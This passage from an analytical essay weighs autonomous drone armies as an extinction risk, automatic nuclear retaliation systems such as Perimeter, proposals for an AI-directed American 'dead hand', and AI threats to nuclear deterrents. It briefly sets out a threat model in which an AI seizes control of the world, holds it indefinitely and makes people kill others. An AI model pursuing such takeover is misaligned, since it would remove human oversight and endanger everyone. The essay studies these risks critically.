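RAND did not treat an army of autonomous weapons as a separate threat, but its requirements help to test Turchin's scenario. Software would already control a drone army's weapons. Deception might be unnecessary, because governments in an arms race would build the drones openly and for their own reasons. The maintenance requirement would be much harder to meet, because most current machines would stop within hours or days without people.

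Vermeer and Turchin disagree more sharply over the objective. Vermeer writes that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, while Turchin's worst case depends on an accidental order. Both could be right, because they describe different stages. Nobody could build and distribute billions of drones by accident, but once the drones existed, a single mistake might launch them. RAND studied threats in which somebody would have to prepare the means of extinction deliberately, so its conclusion does not apply directly to an arsenal that governments had built for another war.

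None of this produces a reliable probability. Vermeer says that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0 to 10 percent, and his team doubted that such predictions help policymakers. Axios also notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. That limit applies to Turchin's 1 percent estimate too.

### Why the last deaths are the hardest to cause

A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. To reduce the population to 4,000, a catastrophe would have to kill all but one person in every two million.

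Those survivors would tend to be the hardest people to reach, such as people on remote islands, crews at sea, and communities that had already cut themselves off. Weapons kill the people who are easiest to reach first, so each further death takes more searching and a longer journey. Aguirre's $400 per death might be a fair guess for a crowded city, but it is a poor guide to the cost in a fishing village 2,000 kilometres from the nearest port.

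Survivors would also learn to protect themselves. *Extinction of the human species* points out that for humans to go extinct, people would have to die in every kind of environment they live in and also fail to understand and respond to the threat. People who knew that drones were hunting them could hide, move at night or shoot the drones down.

The search would depend heavily on hiding and distance. If a small solar-charged drone covered Turchin's 10 kilometres a day and noticed everyone within 500 metres of its path, it would search 10 square kilometres a day, or 3,650 a year. The land outside Antarctica covers about 135 million square kilometres, so roughly 37,000 such drones could search all of it once a year.

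That number is surprisingly small, but the calculation makes every assumption in the drones' favour. It assumes that they are spread evenly over the world, never break down and can see through roofs and trees, and that nobody moves into an area they have already searched. Because such drones could not cross oceans, people on remote islands might be safe unless something carried the drones there.

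A much more capable AI might not need to find every survivor quickly. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, argues that an AI that had taken control of the world could keep it for billions of years, so a few thousand survivors would only delay extinction. Such an AI could also make some people kill others. This is a serious objection to treating scattered survivors as a guarantee of safety, but it depends on an AI that can plan, rule and maintain itself, perhaps with human labour. A leftover drone army with a fixed program could do none of these things, and its batteries and motors would limit how long it could operate.

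### If something else kills most people first

Turchin doubts that nuclear weapons, disease or drones alone would cause human extinction, except in an extreme case. If drones alone killed nine-tenths of humanity, about 800 million people would remain. But he thinks drones could be "the last straw" in a larger catastrophe. In the world war he imagines, nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, disease could spread to remote places, and drones could attack people who were scattered or only lightly protected.

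RAND's report similarly concludes that a disease would not have to kill more than 99 percent of people to lead to extinction if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres, according to a passage quoted in The Sociable. A collapsed society would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, even if enough people had survived to rebuild. These interactions are poorly understood. Most researchers study one catastrophe at a time, a problem that Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* raises in discussing how a failure of climate engineering might combine with another disaster.

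If a disease left 820,000 people alive, the number of drones would no longer be the main obstacle to killing the survivors. Two drones per survivor would be 1.64 million, little more than a third of what Ukraine made in 2025. Even 14 per survivor would require only about two years of Russian and Ukrainian output.

Finding and reaching the survivors would still be difficult, and the first catastrophe would make both harder. If nearly everyone had died, few people would remain to charge the drones or move them between continents. Drones in a warehouse would stay there unless somebody had already automated their launch. Those already deployed would mostly be near battlefields, while many of the survivors would be far away. Their targeting instructions would also have to include civilians, because a drone programmed to attack only tanks would not pursue a family in the mountains.

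Machines might still contribute to extinction without hunting anyone down, because humanity would also die out if the remaining people could not feed themselves or have children. Armed machines that attacked anything moving near a port, a grain store or good farmland could keep a weakened population from recovering, much as mines keep people off their fields today. A population of a few thousand might not survive losses that a country of millions could absorb. This is an inference from how mines work, and nobody has tested how large the effect would be.

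The order of events also makes a war after extinction less likely. If a disease killed everyone in peacetime, most weapons would be switched off in storage and no war would follow. For fighting to continue, people would have to launch the machines before they died, and the machines would have to keep working until the last person was gone. Turchin thinks people in sealed bunkers could survive for months, and the crew of a nuclear submarine for half a year or more. Nearly all of today's armed robots and drones would have stopped by then, so the last people would probably outlast the machines unless the machines could wait, recharge or maintain themselves for years.

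## How a robot war compares with automatic nuclear retaliation

No government has announced a robot army meant to fight on after the government itself is destroyed, but the Soviet Union built a nuclear system for that purpose in the 1980s. American strategists had been arguing about such systems since at least 1960. Their arguments show what a government could hope to gain from weapons that act after its leaders are dead, and why so few governments have wanted them.

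### Why leaders might leave retaliation to a machine

If an enemy ignores the threat of nuclear retaliation and destroys a country, firing back saves nobody. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) reproduces a passage in which Kahn imagines an American president after a Soviet attack. Kahn thought that once the president's anger cooled, he would see that he could not undo the damage, and saving what was left might make more sense to him than revenge. An enemy who expects the president to reason this way may decide that the threat of retaliation is empty.

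In an essay first published in 1978 and included in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely threatening to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. He argues that if the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, cripple the world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout and dust to the air to finish off the human race.

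Kavka concludes that the nation's leaders would be right to form an intention that they would be wrong to carry out. He also argues that rational and morally good leaders cannot form that intention, because nobody can rationally intend an act while believing that the reasons against it are decisive. They would first have to make themselves worse people, for example by learning to value revenge above innocent lives.

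Leaders could also hand the decision to what Kavka calls a retaliation agent, such as a person known for wanting revenge or a machine programmed to retaliate automatically. A machine has no conscience and cannot reconsider, so the enemy has less reason to doubt that it will retaliate. The leaders still make a moral choice, but they make it when they switch the machine on, before anyone has attacked.

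The case for automatic retaliation is weaker if a government can deter an attack without making retaliation certain. Kavka himself says that bluffing will generally be promising and that few real situations would meet all his conditions. Kahn thought an enemy must feel some qualms even if fairly sure that the United States would not rationally retaliate. He also suggested that a small risk of utter destruction may deter nations better than the certainty of lesser damage. By that reasoning, a country with well-hidden missile submarines hardly needs automation, since an attacker would have to risk its own cities on the hope that the surviving crews would refuse to fire.

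### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960; reprinted in part by Air Force Magazine in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*). He imagines a $10 billion device whose only function is to destroy all human life. It might lie thousands of feet underground, out of an enemy's reach. A computer connected to hundreds of sensors across the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country.

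Kahn then imagines a version for lesser offences. The United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, give the computer enough information to follow world affairs, and announce that any violation would end the world. Kahn objects that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and that the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from having such a machine.

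Wohlstetter lists the six qualities that Kahn wanted in a deterrent:

- frightening
- inexorable, so that the enemy cannot stop or escape it
- persuasive
- cheap
- not prone to accidents
- controllable

The doomsday machine would be extremely frightening, inexorable and persuasive. It was imagined to cost only about a fifth of what the United States spent on defence in 1960. Kahn noted that coding errors could be a serious problem, but he rejected the device mainly because nobody could control it. He wrote that if deterrence failed, the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically."

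He would still have objected if leaders had been given a switch. He doubted that the United States or NATO would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. He thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions to the point of surrender. He had once been wary of discussing the idea in case a colonel issued a formal requirement for it, but everyone he asked found it unacceptable.

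Kahn meant the doomsday machine as a caricature. According to Air Force Magazine's introduction, he was attacking the common belief of the time that any nuclear war would be total and unstoppable. He worried more about what he called the homicide pact machine, an arrangement in which an attack automatically leads each side to destroy the other. The pact had many of the same faults in a milder form, but people no longer found it bizarre.

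### How Perimeter works

Perimeter resembles the homicide pact more than the doomsday machine, because it would fire ordinary nuclear missiles at an enemy. Soviet leaders feared that accurate American missiles launched from submarines close to the coast could kill them within minutes. The military began work on the system in 1974, started flight tests in 1979 and put it into service in January 1985, although KPBS (2009) gives the year as 1984.

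Much of the public description comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces who helped to develop Perimeter. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, an extract from his 2009 article for Wired, reports Yarynich's account of its purpose. The Soviet Union would be able to strike back even if an American attack had destroyed the Kremlin and the defence ministry, cut communications and killed every general. As Yarynich described it to Thompson, the system works in five steps:

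1. A senior official switches it on during a crisis. At other times it lies mostly dormant.
2. Sensors that measure ground shock, radiation and air pressure look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If the sensors register an explosion, the system checks its links to the war room of the General Staff, the military's central command. If the links work and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, it shuts down, since living commanders can presumably order retaliation themselves.
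4. If the links are dead, the system passes the authority to launch to the crew on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The crew can then launch command rockets, which fly across the country and broadcast the order to fire to the remaining nuclear missiles.

Perimeter is therefore fail-deadly only under certain conditions. A loss of contact with Moscow could start a war only if someone had switched the system on and its sensors had registered an explosion. An autonomous weapon without a radio link does not check for either condition.

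### How much of it is automatic

Accounts differ on the crew's role. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described the system to the New York Times in 1993 as largely automatic. Once officers had switched it on, it would signal the command rockets to launch on its own if it detected signs of a nuclear attack on Moscow and a break in communications. He added that many Russian missiles could fire without further human action. By 2007 he was calling the system semi-automatic.

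David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, says that three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground make the final decision on whether to launch the rockets. He says the Soviets also drew up plans for a machine that would launch without any human action, but thought the idea was crazy when they looked at it. According to a short notice by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a single man makes the decision.

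Former Soviet officials contradicted one another about automatic missile launch in interviews with an American contractor in the early 1990s. General Varfolomey Korobushin said that Russia had a system that would launch all its missiles automatically, even if every command centre had been destroyed. General Andrian Danilevich said that the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, who had helped to run a missile research institute, said that the head of the General Staff had rejected the automatic design on Korobushin's advice.

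These officials may have had two designs in mind, a fully automatic one that the leadership rejected and a semi-automatic one that it built. That would fit both Hoffman's account and Yarynich's, and most later sources agree that a crew has to act. But the evidence comes mostly from the memories of a few insiders, and Russia has never let outsiders inspect the system.

The officers in the bunker would have the same moral reasons not to retaliate that Kavka describes, and they might refuse, which brings back part of the problem that automation was meant to solve. Their presence makes an accidental war less likely but retaliation less certain. They would still be under great pressure to launch, since every instrument would indicate a nuclear attack on their country and nobody would be left to give them other orders.

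Russian officials have confirmed that the system exists but have said little about how it works now, and their statements leave unclear how much the crew still decides. The commander of the missile forces said in 2011 that it was operational. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of those forces, said it had been improved and was working, but warned that it might become ineffective after the United States left a treaty limiting medium-range missiles. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump in the summer of 2025. Trump announced on 1 August that he had responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to new positions.

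### A deterrent that its owners kept secret

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the title character makes the best-known objection to a secret system, that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it. The Soviet leader in the film installs the device before telling anyone. A rogue American commander then sends bombers, and a single bomb sets it off. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn at RAND, recalls in an excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that Kubrick took the doomsday machine from Kahn and had discussed it with him.

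The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, partly because its leaders feared that the United States might find a way to disable it. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's explanation that the Soviets built the system partly to deter themselves. A leader who sees a warning of incoming missiles and fears he will be dead in ten minutes has a strong reason to fire at once. If he can switch on Perimeter, he can wait to see whether the warning is real, knowing that retaliation will follow even if he dies. Used this way, the system can help prevent an accidental war even if the enemy doesn't know it exists.

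It is harder to tell whether Perimeter influenced American leaders. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, write that once the United States learned of Perimeter, its nuclear doctrine signalled that the Soviet leadership would not be a direct target. They do not show that learning of Perimeter caused this. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* says that Perimeter had been an open secret since 1993, after the Cold War had ended. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied that he hoped to God the Soviets had been "more sensible than that".

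### How a robot army would differ

A government could try to use a robot army the way Perimeter uses missiles, by ordering it to keep attacking the enemy whatever happened at home. The table compares the two. The entries for the robot army are inferences from how today's machines work, since no such force exists.

| | Perimeter | Robot army with an open-ended order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An official switches it on, sensors register a nuclear explosion, and links to the General Staff go dead | The order to attack; deployed machines need no further trigger when their government falls |
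| Duration | Hours | Hours or days for most of today's machines; perhaps years for machines that wait or recharge; longer if factories keep supplying them |
| Chance of recall | Good until the crew launches the command rockets; none for a missile in flight | Lasts as long as someone has the codes and the machines have working receivers |
| What runs out | Missiles, almost at once | Power, ammunition, spare parts or targets |
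| Who is hit | Places that planners chose beforehand, and people elsewhere through fallout and smoke | Whatever matches the target description within reach, possibly including neutrals and the owner's own survivors |
| Whether it deters | Yes, if the enemy knows of it and believes in it | Less strongly, because the damage is slower and an enemy can defend against it |

The greatest difference is how long the attack lasts. A land-based intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target and a submarine-launched one about 15, according to Lowther and McGiffin. Even in 1958, when aircraft would have carried most bombs, the US Air Force expected the first phase of a nuclear war to be over within four hours, according to a news report that Kahn cited. Perimeter might wait up to an hour before acting, but its missiles would still land the same day. Some submarines could fire later.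 Fallout would go on killing people long afterwards, but by then few or no weapons would be left to launch.

A robot army would do its damage gradually and could continue for as long as its supplies lasted. That gives the enemy time to evacuate towns, put up nets, jam signals and learn how the machines behave, as both armies have done in Ukraine. An attacker planning a first strike might accept a long and damaging fight against leftover robots but not the loss of its capital in half an hour. The slower weapon could still be worse in one respect for the people living among the machines, because they might face new attacks for months, whereas survivors of a nuclear exchange can start to rebuild once the fallout has decayed enough.

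Measured against Kahn's six qualities, a robot army is less frightening than a nuclear arsenal and much less inexorable, because defenders can shoot robots down. It could be cheaper, depending on its size, and easier to control if the machines have receivers and end conditions. But an enemy could steal the recall code or wait for a time limit to expire, so each feature that makes the force more controllable also makes it less inexorable. Nuclear planners face the same trade-off, but a missile's short flight leaves an enemy little time to exploit a recall signal.

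An enemy can count robots from satellite photographs but cannot see whether their software will stop them when their government falls. A government could therefore claim to have given an open-ended order to fight on when it had not, or give one and keep it secret. A secret order would be just as dangerous as an announced one but would deter nobody, because deterrence depends on what the enemy believes. The same is true of an open-ended order that came from a programming mistake or a hack, since nobody would have known about it in time to announce it.

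A secret robot army also could not calm its own leaders the way Perimeter was meant to, unless they trusted it to do enough damage after their deaths. A leader who had only robots to retaliate after his death might still want to fire the missiles while he could.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin argue that the United States may need an automatic system because its leaders have less and less time to decide how to respond to an attack. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Missiles cut the warning to 30 minutes and then to 15, and an engineer they quote thinks a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave only six minutes between launch and impact. Other cruise missiles fly low and change course, so radar may not detect them until very late, which could tempt an enemy to strike first.

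They discuss three other remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles that move by road and rail. It could adopt a policy of attacking first when intelligence shows that an enemy is about to strike. Or it could place its own fast weapons near the enemy's borders, in the hope that shared danger would lead to arms control. They see serious drawbacks in all three and propose a fourth, in which the president decides in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and AI then detects the attack, picks the matching answer and directs the forces.

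The American system that Lowther and McGiffin propose would go further than Perimeter, which responds only after a nuclear explosion on Russian territory. It could fire on its own assessment of incoming weapons, before any had landed. Lowther and McGiffin concede that AI often fails and that no machine can learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program learns the board game Go.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks five years later, refined the plan. A newly elected president would review a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only speed up the warning and remind the president of the earlier choice. In a crisis, the president could switch it to automatic and tell the enemy, which answers Dr. Strangelove's complaint that a doomsday machine is pointless if it is kept secret. Several differently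 designed algorithms would have to agree on each piece of data, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

The two men point out that the United States has used a fail-deadly device before. Early B-52 bombers carried a system that would set off their nuclear bombs if enemy defences disabled the crew and the plane fell below a set altitude. They also note that the current arrangement is poor, because a president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning and choose, and presidents do not take part in the exercises that rehearse the decision. This criticism is the strongest part of their case, although it supports training presidents at least as much as it supports automation.

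In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replies that the threat has hardly changed. Russia's new Avangard glider follows an unpredictable path, but over a long distance it is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more time to respond. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. The Poseidon torpedo can hit only coastal targets, so it could not reach the headquarters of US nuclear forces in Nebraska and would be unlikely to get close enough to Washington to threaten its leaders. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, where a surprise attack on the mainland cannot destroy them.

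O'Brien also doubts that a machine could understand a crisis. Go players can see every stone on the board, but in a nuclear crisis the enemy feeds false information to sensors and then starts destroying them. He does see a use for AI in sorting intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship at a nuclear storage site near the Arctic and again in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis. A program that had made the connection earlier would have helped leaders while leaving the decisions to them.

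He suggests cheaper ways to protect the president's ability to respond, including mobile command posts, spare communication links and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. Another is the letter of last resort, which British prime ministers write for the captain of each missile submarine to open if the government has been destroyed. Like Perimeter, the letter provides for the death of the leadership, but a person has to read it, hours or days later, and can look for other evidence before acting.

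Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, reports similar objections from Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust what an automatic system reports. In one study, pilots said they would not believe an engine-fire warning without other evidence, but in a simulator they did, and afterwards they wrongly remembered seeing such evidence. Horowitz fears that a future warning officer might defer to the computer in the same way, or that there might be no officer at all. Keeping a person in the system may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

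Horowitz's other technical objection is that no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so designers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks. Lowther and McGiffin answer in part that existing satellites collect plenty of data for narrow tasks, such as recognising the heat of a missile launch. Designers still have no real nuclear attacks to train a system on, even though AI has improved greatly since 2019. Recognising a launch is also easier than judging what it means.

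The argument depends on whether retaliation has to be fast. Horowitz thinks it does not, because a country whose forces can survive an attack can always answer later. Lowther and McGiffin reply that waiting for a second strike means accepting a first one, with many American deaths. But an automatic launch would not stop missiles already on their way. It could save lives only by discouraging the attack beforehand, and submarines that could survive an attack already do much to discourage one.

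### What a false alarm would do

The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed on 26 September 1983 is a useful test of these designs. The Soviet warning computers first reported one American missile and later four more. After several minutes, ground radar had not confirmed any of them, though it could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. The alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations with the United States were very bad. Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not filling in the military diary. Engineers later corrected the fault by checking the warnings against a satellite in a different orbit.

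Perimeter was not yet in service, but even if it had been, the alarm should not have triggered it, since no bomb had exploded and Moscow could still communicate. Kahn's doomsday machine would not have gone off either, because it also responded to explosions. Both systems could still retaliate by mistake in other circumstances. If one of the Soviet Union's own warheads had exploded by accident during a crisis and communications had then failed, Perimeter would have detected the signs of attack it was built to detect, and only the crew could have stopped it.

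Lowther and McGiffin's system in automatic mode would be more exposed to the kind of error that Petrov faced, because it would act on a warning of incoming weapons. They say that American practice is to confirm a satellite's warning with radar, which would probably have caught the 1983 mistake. But they worry most about weapons that radar detects late or not at all. Waiting for radar would use up the minutes the system is meant to save, and acting without it would mean relying on a single kind of sensor, as the Soviet computers did.

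Nobody knows how often an automatic system would act by mistake, but even a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of a false activation is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 50 years, a yearly risk of 0.1 percent adds up to about 5 percent, and a yearly risk of 1 percent to about 39 percent. If two rival countries each had a system with a 1 percent yearly risk, the chance of at least one false activation in 50 years would be about 63 percent.

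These figures are illustrations, and the real risk would vary from year to year. A system that officials switch on only in a crisis runs much less of the time, which lowers the total risk. But a crisis is also when sensors are most likely to fail or pick up misleading signals, and when a mistaken launch is most likely to provoke retaliation.

An automatic system could still be worth having if it prevented more attacks than it caused. Suppose an enemy had a 0.2 percent chance each year of trying to destroy the government in a surprise attack, and automation cut this to 0.1 percent. A false-activation rate of 0.1 percent a year would cancel the benefit. Kahn asked people to choose between a force that no enemy could destroy but that carried a 1 percent risk of accidental war, and one that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack. Most preferred to risk the attack.

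False starts would probably happen more often in a robot army, because it has many more parts that can go wrong. If each of 100 separate units had a 0.1 percent chance a year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year would be nearly 10 percent. Each mistake would do far less harm than a nuclear launch, and living commanders could often limit it. The exceptions are a software fault that affects every unit at once and a robot attack that the enemy mistakes for the start of a nuclear war.

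### Promises to keep people in control

Several governments have promised that people will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made this promise in a 2022 paper for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision. Russia did not join either statement.

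Promises of this kind are not legally binding. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly voted by a large majority for a resolution on the dangers of using AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it, and General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in spring 2026 was another forum, but these conferences work by consensus, and those of 2015 and 2022 failed to agree on a final document. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

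The wording also allows a lot of automation. Russia could say that Perimeter keeps people in control, because an official has to switch it on and a crew has to launch the rockets. Lowther and McGiffin could say the same of their automatic mode, in which the president has chosen every response beforehand. Türkiye has taken a similar position on autonomous weapons. A clearer promise would require a living person to decide after the warning arrives, with the power to refuse. That would rule out the automatic mode but allow the version of Perimeter that Hoffman describes.

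None of these promises covers robots with conventional weapons. A government could keep every nuclear weapon under human control and still order a robot army to keep fighting after the government itself was destroyed. Only the law of war and the non-binding September 2026 document on autonomous weapons would restrict such an order.

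## Whether autonomous systems could destroy a nuclear deterrent

A country whose nuclear forces can survive a surprise attack has little need for automatic retaliation. That would change if AI and autonomous vehicles could find the surviving forces and destroy them before they fired. The most detailed recent studies of missile submarines, which are the best-hidden nuclear forces, conclude that this is unlikely for decades. But a government could act on the fear of losing its deterrent long before anyone could destroy it.

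### How nuclear forces survive a first attack

Nuclear deterrence depends on how many warheads a country could still fire after an enemy had struck first. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), write that a government can protect these warheads by putting missiles in reinforced underground silos, hiding them, or owning so many of different kinds that no attack is likely to destroy them all.

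Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear deterrent to find, because seawater blocks radar almost completely and hunters mostly have to listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater, according to Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to hear and have to leave port close to American allies, so their navies keep them mainly in nearby seas, which ships, aircraft and mines can defend. Submarines in port are visible from space, so only those already at sea can be relied on to survive a surprise attack.

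Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. The trucks move between tunnels, bridges and camouflage nets, preferably at night or under cloud. An attacker who loses track of one has to bombard the whole area where it might be.

Parked bombers are easy targets, so in a crisis an air force can protect them by spreading them over many airfields or keeping crews ready to take off within minutes of a warning. In the 1960s the United States kept some armed bombers in the air around the clock. Today neither the United States nor Russia normally keeps nuclear-armed bombers ready for immediate take-off, so an attack without warning could catch most of them on the ground.

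### The case that hiding is getting harder

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is eroding these protections. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a reinforced silo. By their estimate it now has about a 90 percent chance, because missiles have become much more accurate.

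Lieber and Press think concealment is weakening too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and computers that process their data much faster. They also point out that during parts of the Cold War the US Navy followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. They conclude that cutting arsenals may now be dangerous because it leaves an attacker with fewer targets.

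AI could help an attacker most by sifting through surveillance data. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote a 2025 Foreign Affairs article on whether AI will end mutual assured destruction. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy says that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its missile trucks through Beijing, so there are plenty of photographs for training a program to recognise them. Such a program could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb.

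A truck-mounted missile launcher can drive away while a weapon is in flight, so an attacker needs to do more than find it. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports a RAND model of this problem. Even if the attacker knew exactly where a launcher was, covering it with submarine missiles ten minutes away would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads. One or two nuclear cruise missiles launched from nearby would be enough, and even conventional weapons might be enough from a few minutes away. This last possibility worries Geist and Lohn because a government could threaten a conventional attack more believably than a nuclear one. Such an attack would require sensors and weapons near the launchers, deep inside enemy territory, and autonomous machines are an obvious candidate for both.

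At sea, the equivalent would be a fleet of underwater drones that follow each submarine everywhere. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that AI might eventually coordinate swarms of uncrewed vessels to find and follow missile submarines. An article from City St George's, University of London, describes sensors that do not rely on sound, including satellites that detect surface ripples and instruments that measure how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, think submarines may be unable to counter such methods by the 2050s.

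Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the boldest case that autonomous systems could destroy a nuclear deterrent. He thinks a disarming attack has always been physically possible but too expensive. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the country that leads in AI. That country could then use large numbers of radar satellites to spot the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites to detect stationary ones at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to track them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop any missiles that escaped the attack.

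Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold saving is thin. He uses the spending of two rocket companies to show that research, development and administration account for about half to 70 percent of the total. If AI did all that work for free, a rocket would cost about a third to a half as much. The rest of the tenfold saving would have to come from parts and production. He expects parts to get cheaper, citing an instrument for orienting satellites that can sell for over $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand. But a smaller saving would still help an attacker, and he assumes no progress in robotics, which could lower production costs further.

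### Why destroying most of them is not enough

An attacker who destroys nine out of ten submarines has probably failed. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so at least one survives about 65 percent of the time. If the attacker's chance against each submarine rises to 99 percent, at least one survives about 10 percent of the time. An attacker who wanted to be 99 percent sure of destroying all ten would need a 99.9 percent chance against each.

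Mobile missiles make a deterrent much harder to destroy. The last column of the table adds 100 truck launchers to the ten submarines, with the same chance of destroying each.

| Chance of destroying each target | At least one of 10 submarines survives | At least one of 10 submarines and 100 launchers survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | almost certain |
| 99% | 10% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

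Silos raise the same difficulty despite the improvement in accuracy. If one warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, two have a 99 percent chance. An attacker that fired 400 warheads at 200 silos would leave two intact on average, and would have only about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. Three warheads per silo would raise that chance to about 82 percent, but that takes 600 warheads, and the defender might launch its missiles before they arrived.

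All these figures depend on the assumption of independence, meaning that destroying one target doesn't make the attacker more likely to destroy the next. A breakthrough in detection would break that assumption. For example, a new sensor might have a 90 percent chance of exposing all ten submarines, which the attacker would then sink, and a 10 percent chance of exposing none. Each submarine would still face a 90 percent chance of destruction, but the chance that any survive would fall from 65 percent to 10 percent. Ten submarines of the same design, hiding in the same way, therefore give much less protection against such a discovery than the simple calculation suggests. Keeping missiles on trucks and in silos as well helps because a sensor that finds submarines may be useless against them.

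Shared failure can hurt the attacker too. If the defender discovers a trick that fools the sensor, all ten submarines survive. The attacker cannot test for this with a full rehearsal, because moving against every enemy submarine would look like the start of a war. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe an AI system that reported with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

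### How the defender can respond

Defenders can start with inexpensive countermeasures. Lalwani lists nets over roads and decoy trucks that look and move like launchers, and Winter-Levy adds that driving the launchers faster enlarges the area an attacker must hit. At sea, a loudspeaker playing recordings of a submarine can draw hunters away from the real one. In a crisis, a government could also shoot down the satellites watching its launchers, although that would itself be a serious escalation.

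AI that recognises targets can also be fooled. At one of the three RAND workshops that Geist and Lohn describe, held in 2017, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's launchers. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI that generates convincing fakes, disagreed. Researchers had already shown that altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a program misidentify it, and the second group expected governments to use such methods to keep their launchers hidden. Participants who took this view, whom Geist and Lohn call Subversionists, thought these techniques could make a government feel safer, because it could fool an enemy's tracking system, or tempt it to attack, because it thought it could fool the enemy's warning system.

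Stefanick argues that better undersea technology will probably help defenders more than attackers. A country can install and maintain sensors far more easily in its own coastal waters than across a distant ocean, so Russia and China could use them to catch American submarines entering the seas where their own missile submarines hide. The United States also had only 50 nuclear-powered attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 2022, down from 96 in 1985, and in a war it would need them for many tasks besides hunting missile submarines. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

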